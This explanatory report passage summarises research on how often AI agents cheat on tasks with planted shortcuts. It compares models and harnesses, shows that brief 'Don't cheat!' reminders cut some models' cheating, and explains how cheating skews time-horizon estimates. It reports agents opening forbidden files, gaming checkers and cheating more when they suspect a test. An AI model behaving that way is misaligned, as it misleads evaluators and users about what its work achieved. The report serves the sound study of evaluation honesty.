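How often an agent cheated in one category was a poor predictor of how often it cheated in others. Claude Fable 5.1 almost never cheated at board games but cheated in every attempt at preparing documents for clients. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at board games but always cheated in creative writing.

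These rates do not show how often agents cheat in everyday work. In some categories, honest work could not pass. The jigsaw checker rejected the correct number of pieces, and the creative writing checker accepted only text that matched or nearly matched another candidate's story. Phan and colleagues wanted to see what agents do when honest work is difficult, and made success look possible so that agents would not dismiss the task as broken. This is a reasonable way to test behaviour under pressure, but an agent that could have succeeded honestly might have had less reason to open the forbidden file. A low rate does not prove that an agent is honest either, because it covers only the opportunities to cheat that the researchers planted.

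The harness affected these results too. Phan and colleagues ran six models both with their providers' harnesses and with a general one, leaving out the sycophancy category. Muse Spark's average cheating rate rose from 41.6 to 96.6 percent with the general harness, while Astra's fell slightly, from 51.7 to 49.2 percent. A cheating rate, like an ARC-AGI-3 score, therefore describes a model in a particular harness.

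Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less than three newer ones on a matched set of tasks. They found fewer of the clues and acted less often on those they found. They may have found fewer because they were less skilled, but they cannot have ignored the clues they found simply because they failed to notice the opportunity. The older models were still not reliably honest. GPT-5 cheated in 95 percent of its attempts to work out where a photograph was taken.

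The researchers then added a short reminder to the instructions, either to do the work independently or simply "Don't cheat!" They used chess but not Go for the board games in this test:

| Agent | No reminder | "Do your own work" reminder | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

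A reminder of a few words removed most of Astra's cheating, which suggests that it could follow the rule once somebody stated it. The first reminder did not reduce Gemini's cheating. Phan and colleagues warn that an agent may also infer from an explicit prohibition that somebody is checking, so tests with such reminders could underestimate cheating in ordinary use.

Agents cheated in 74.6 percent of attempts in which they expressed a suspicion that the task was testing their honesty, and in 62.3 percent of the others. Suspicion did not necessarily cause the cheating, because an agent that found the planted clue had both more reason to suspect a test and more opportunity to cheat.

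### When cheating counts as success

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR did not consider the figures robust.

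In a hypothetical example, a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 50 percent if those four attempts are excluded. The time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50 percent, so the choice of scoring rule can change it greatly. None of the three rules shows whether the model could have honestly completed the four tasks it cheated on.
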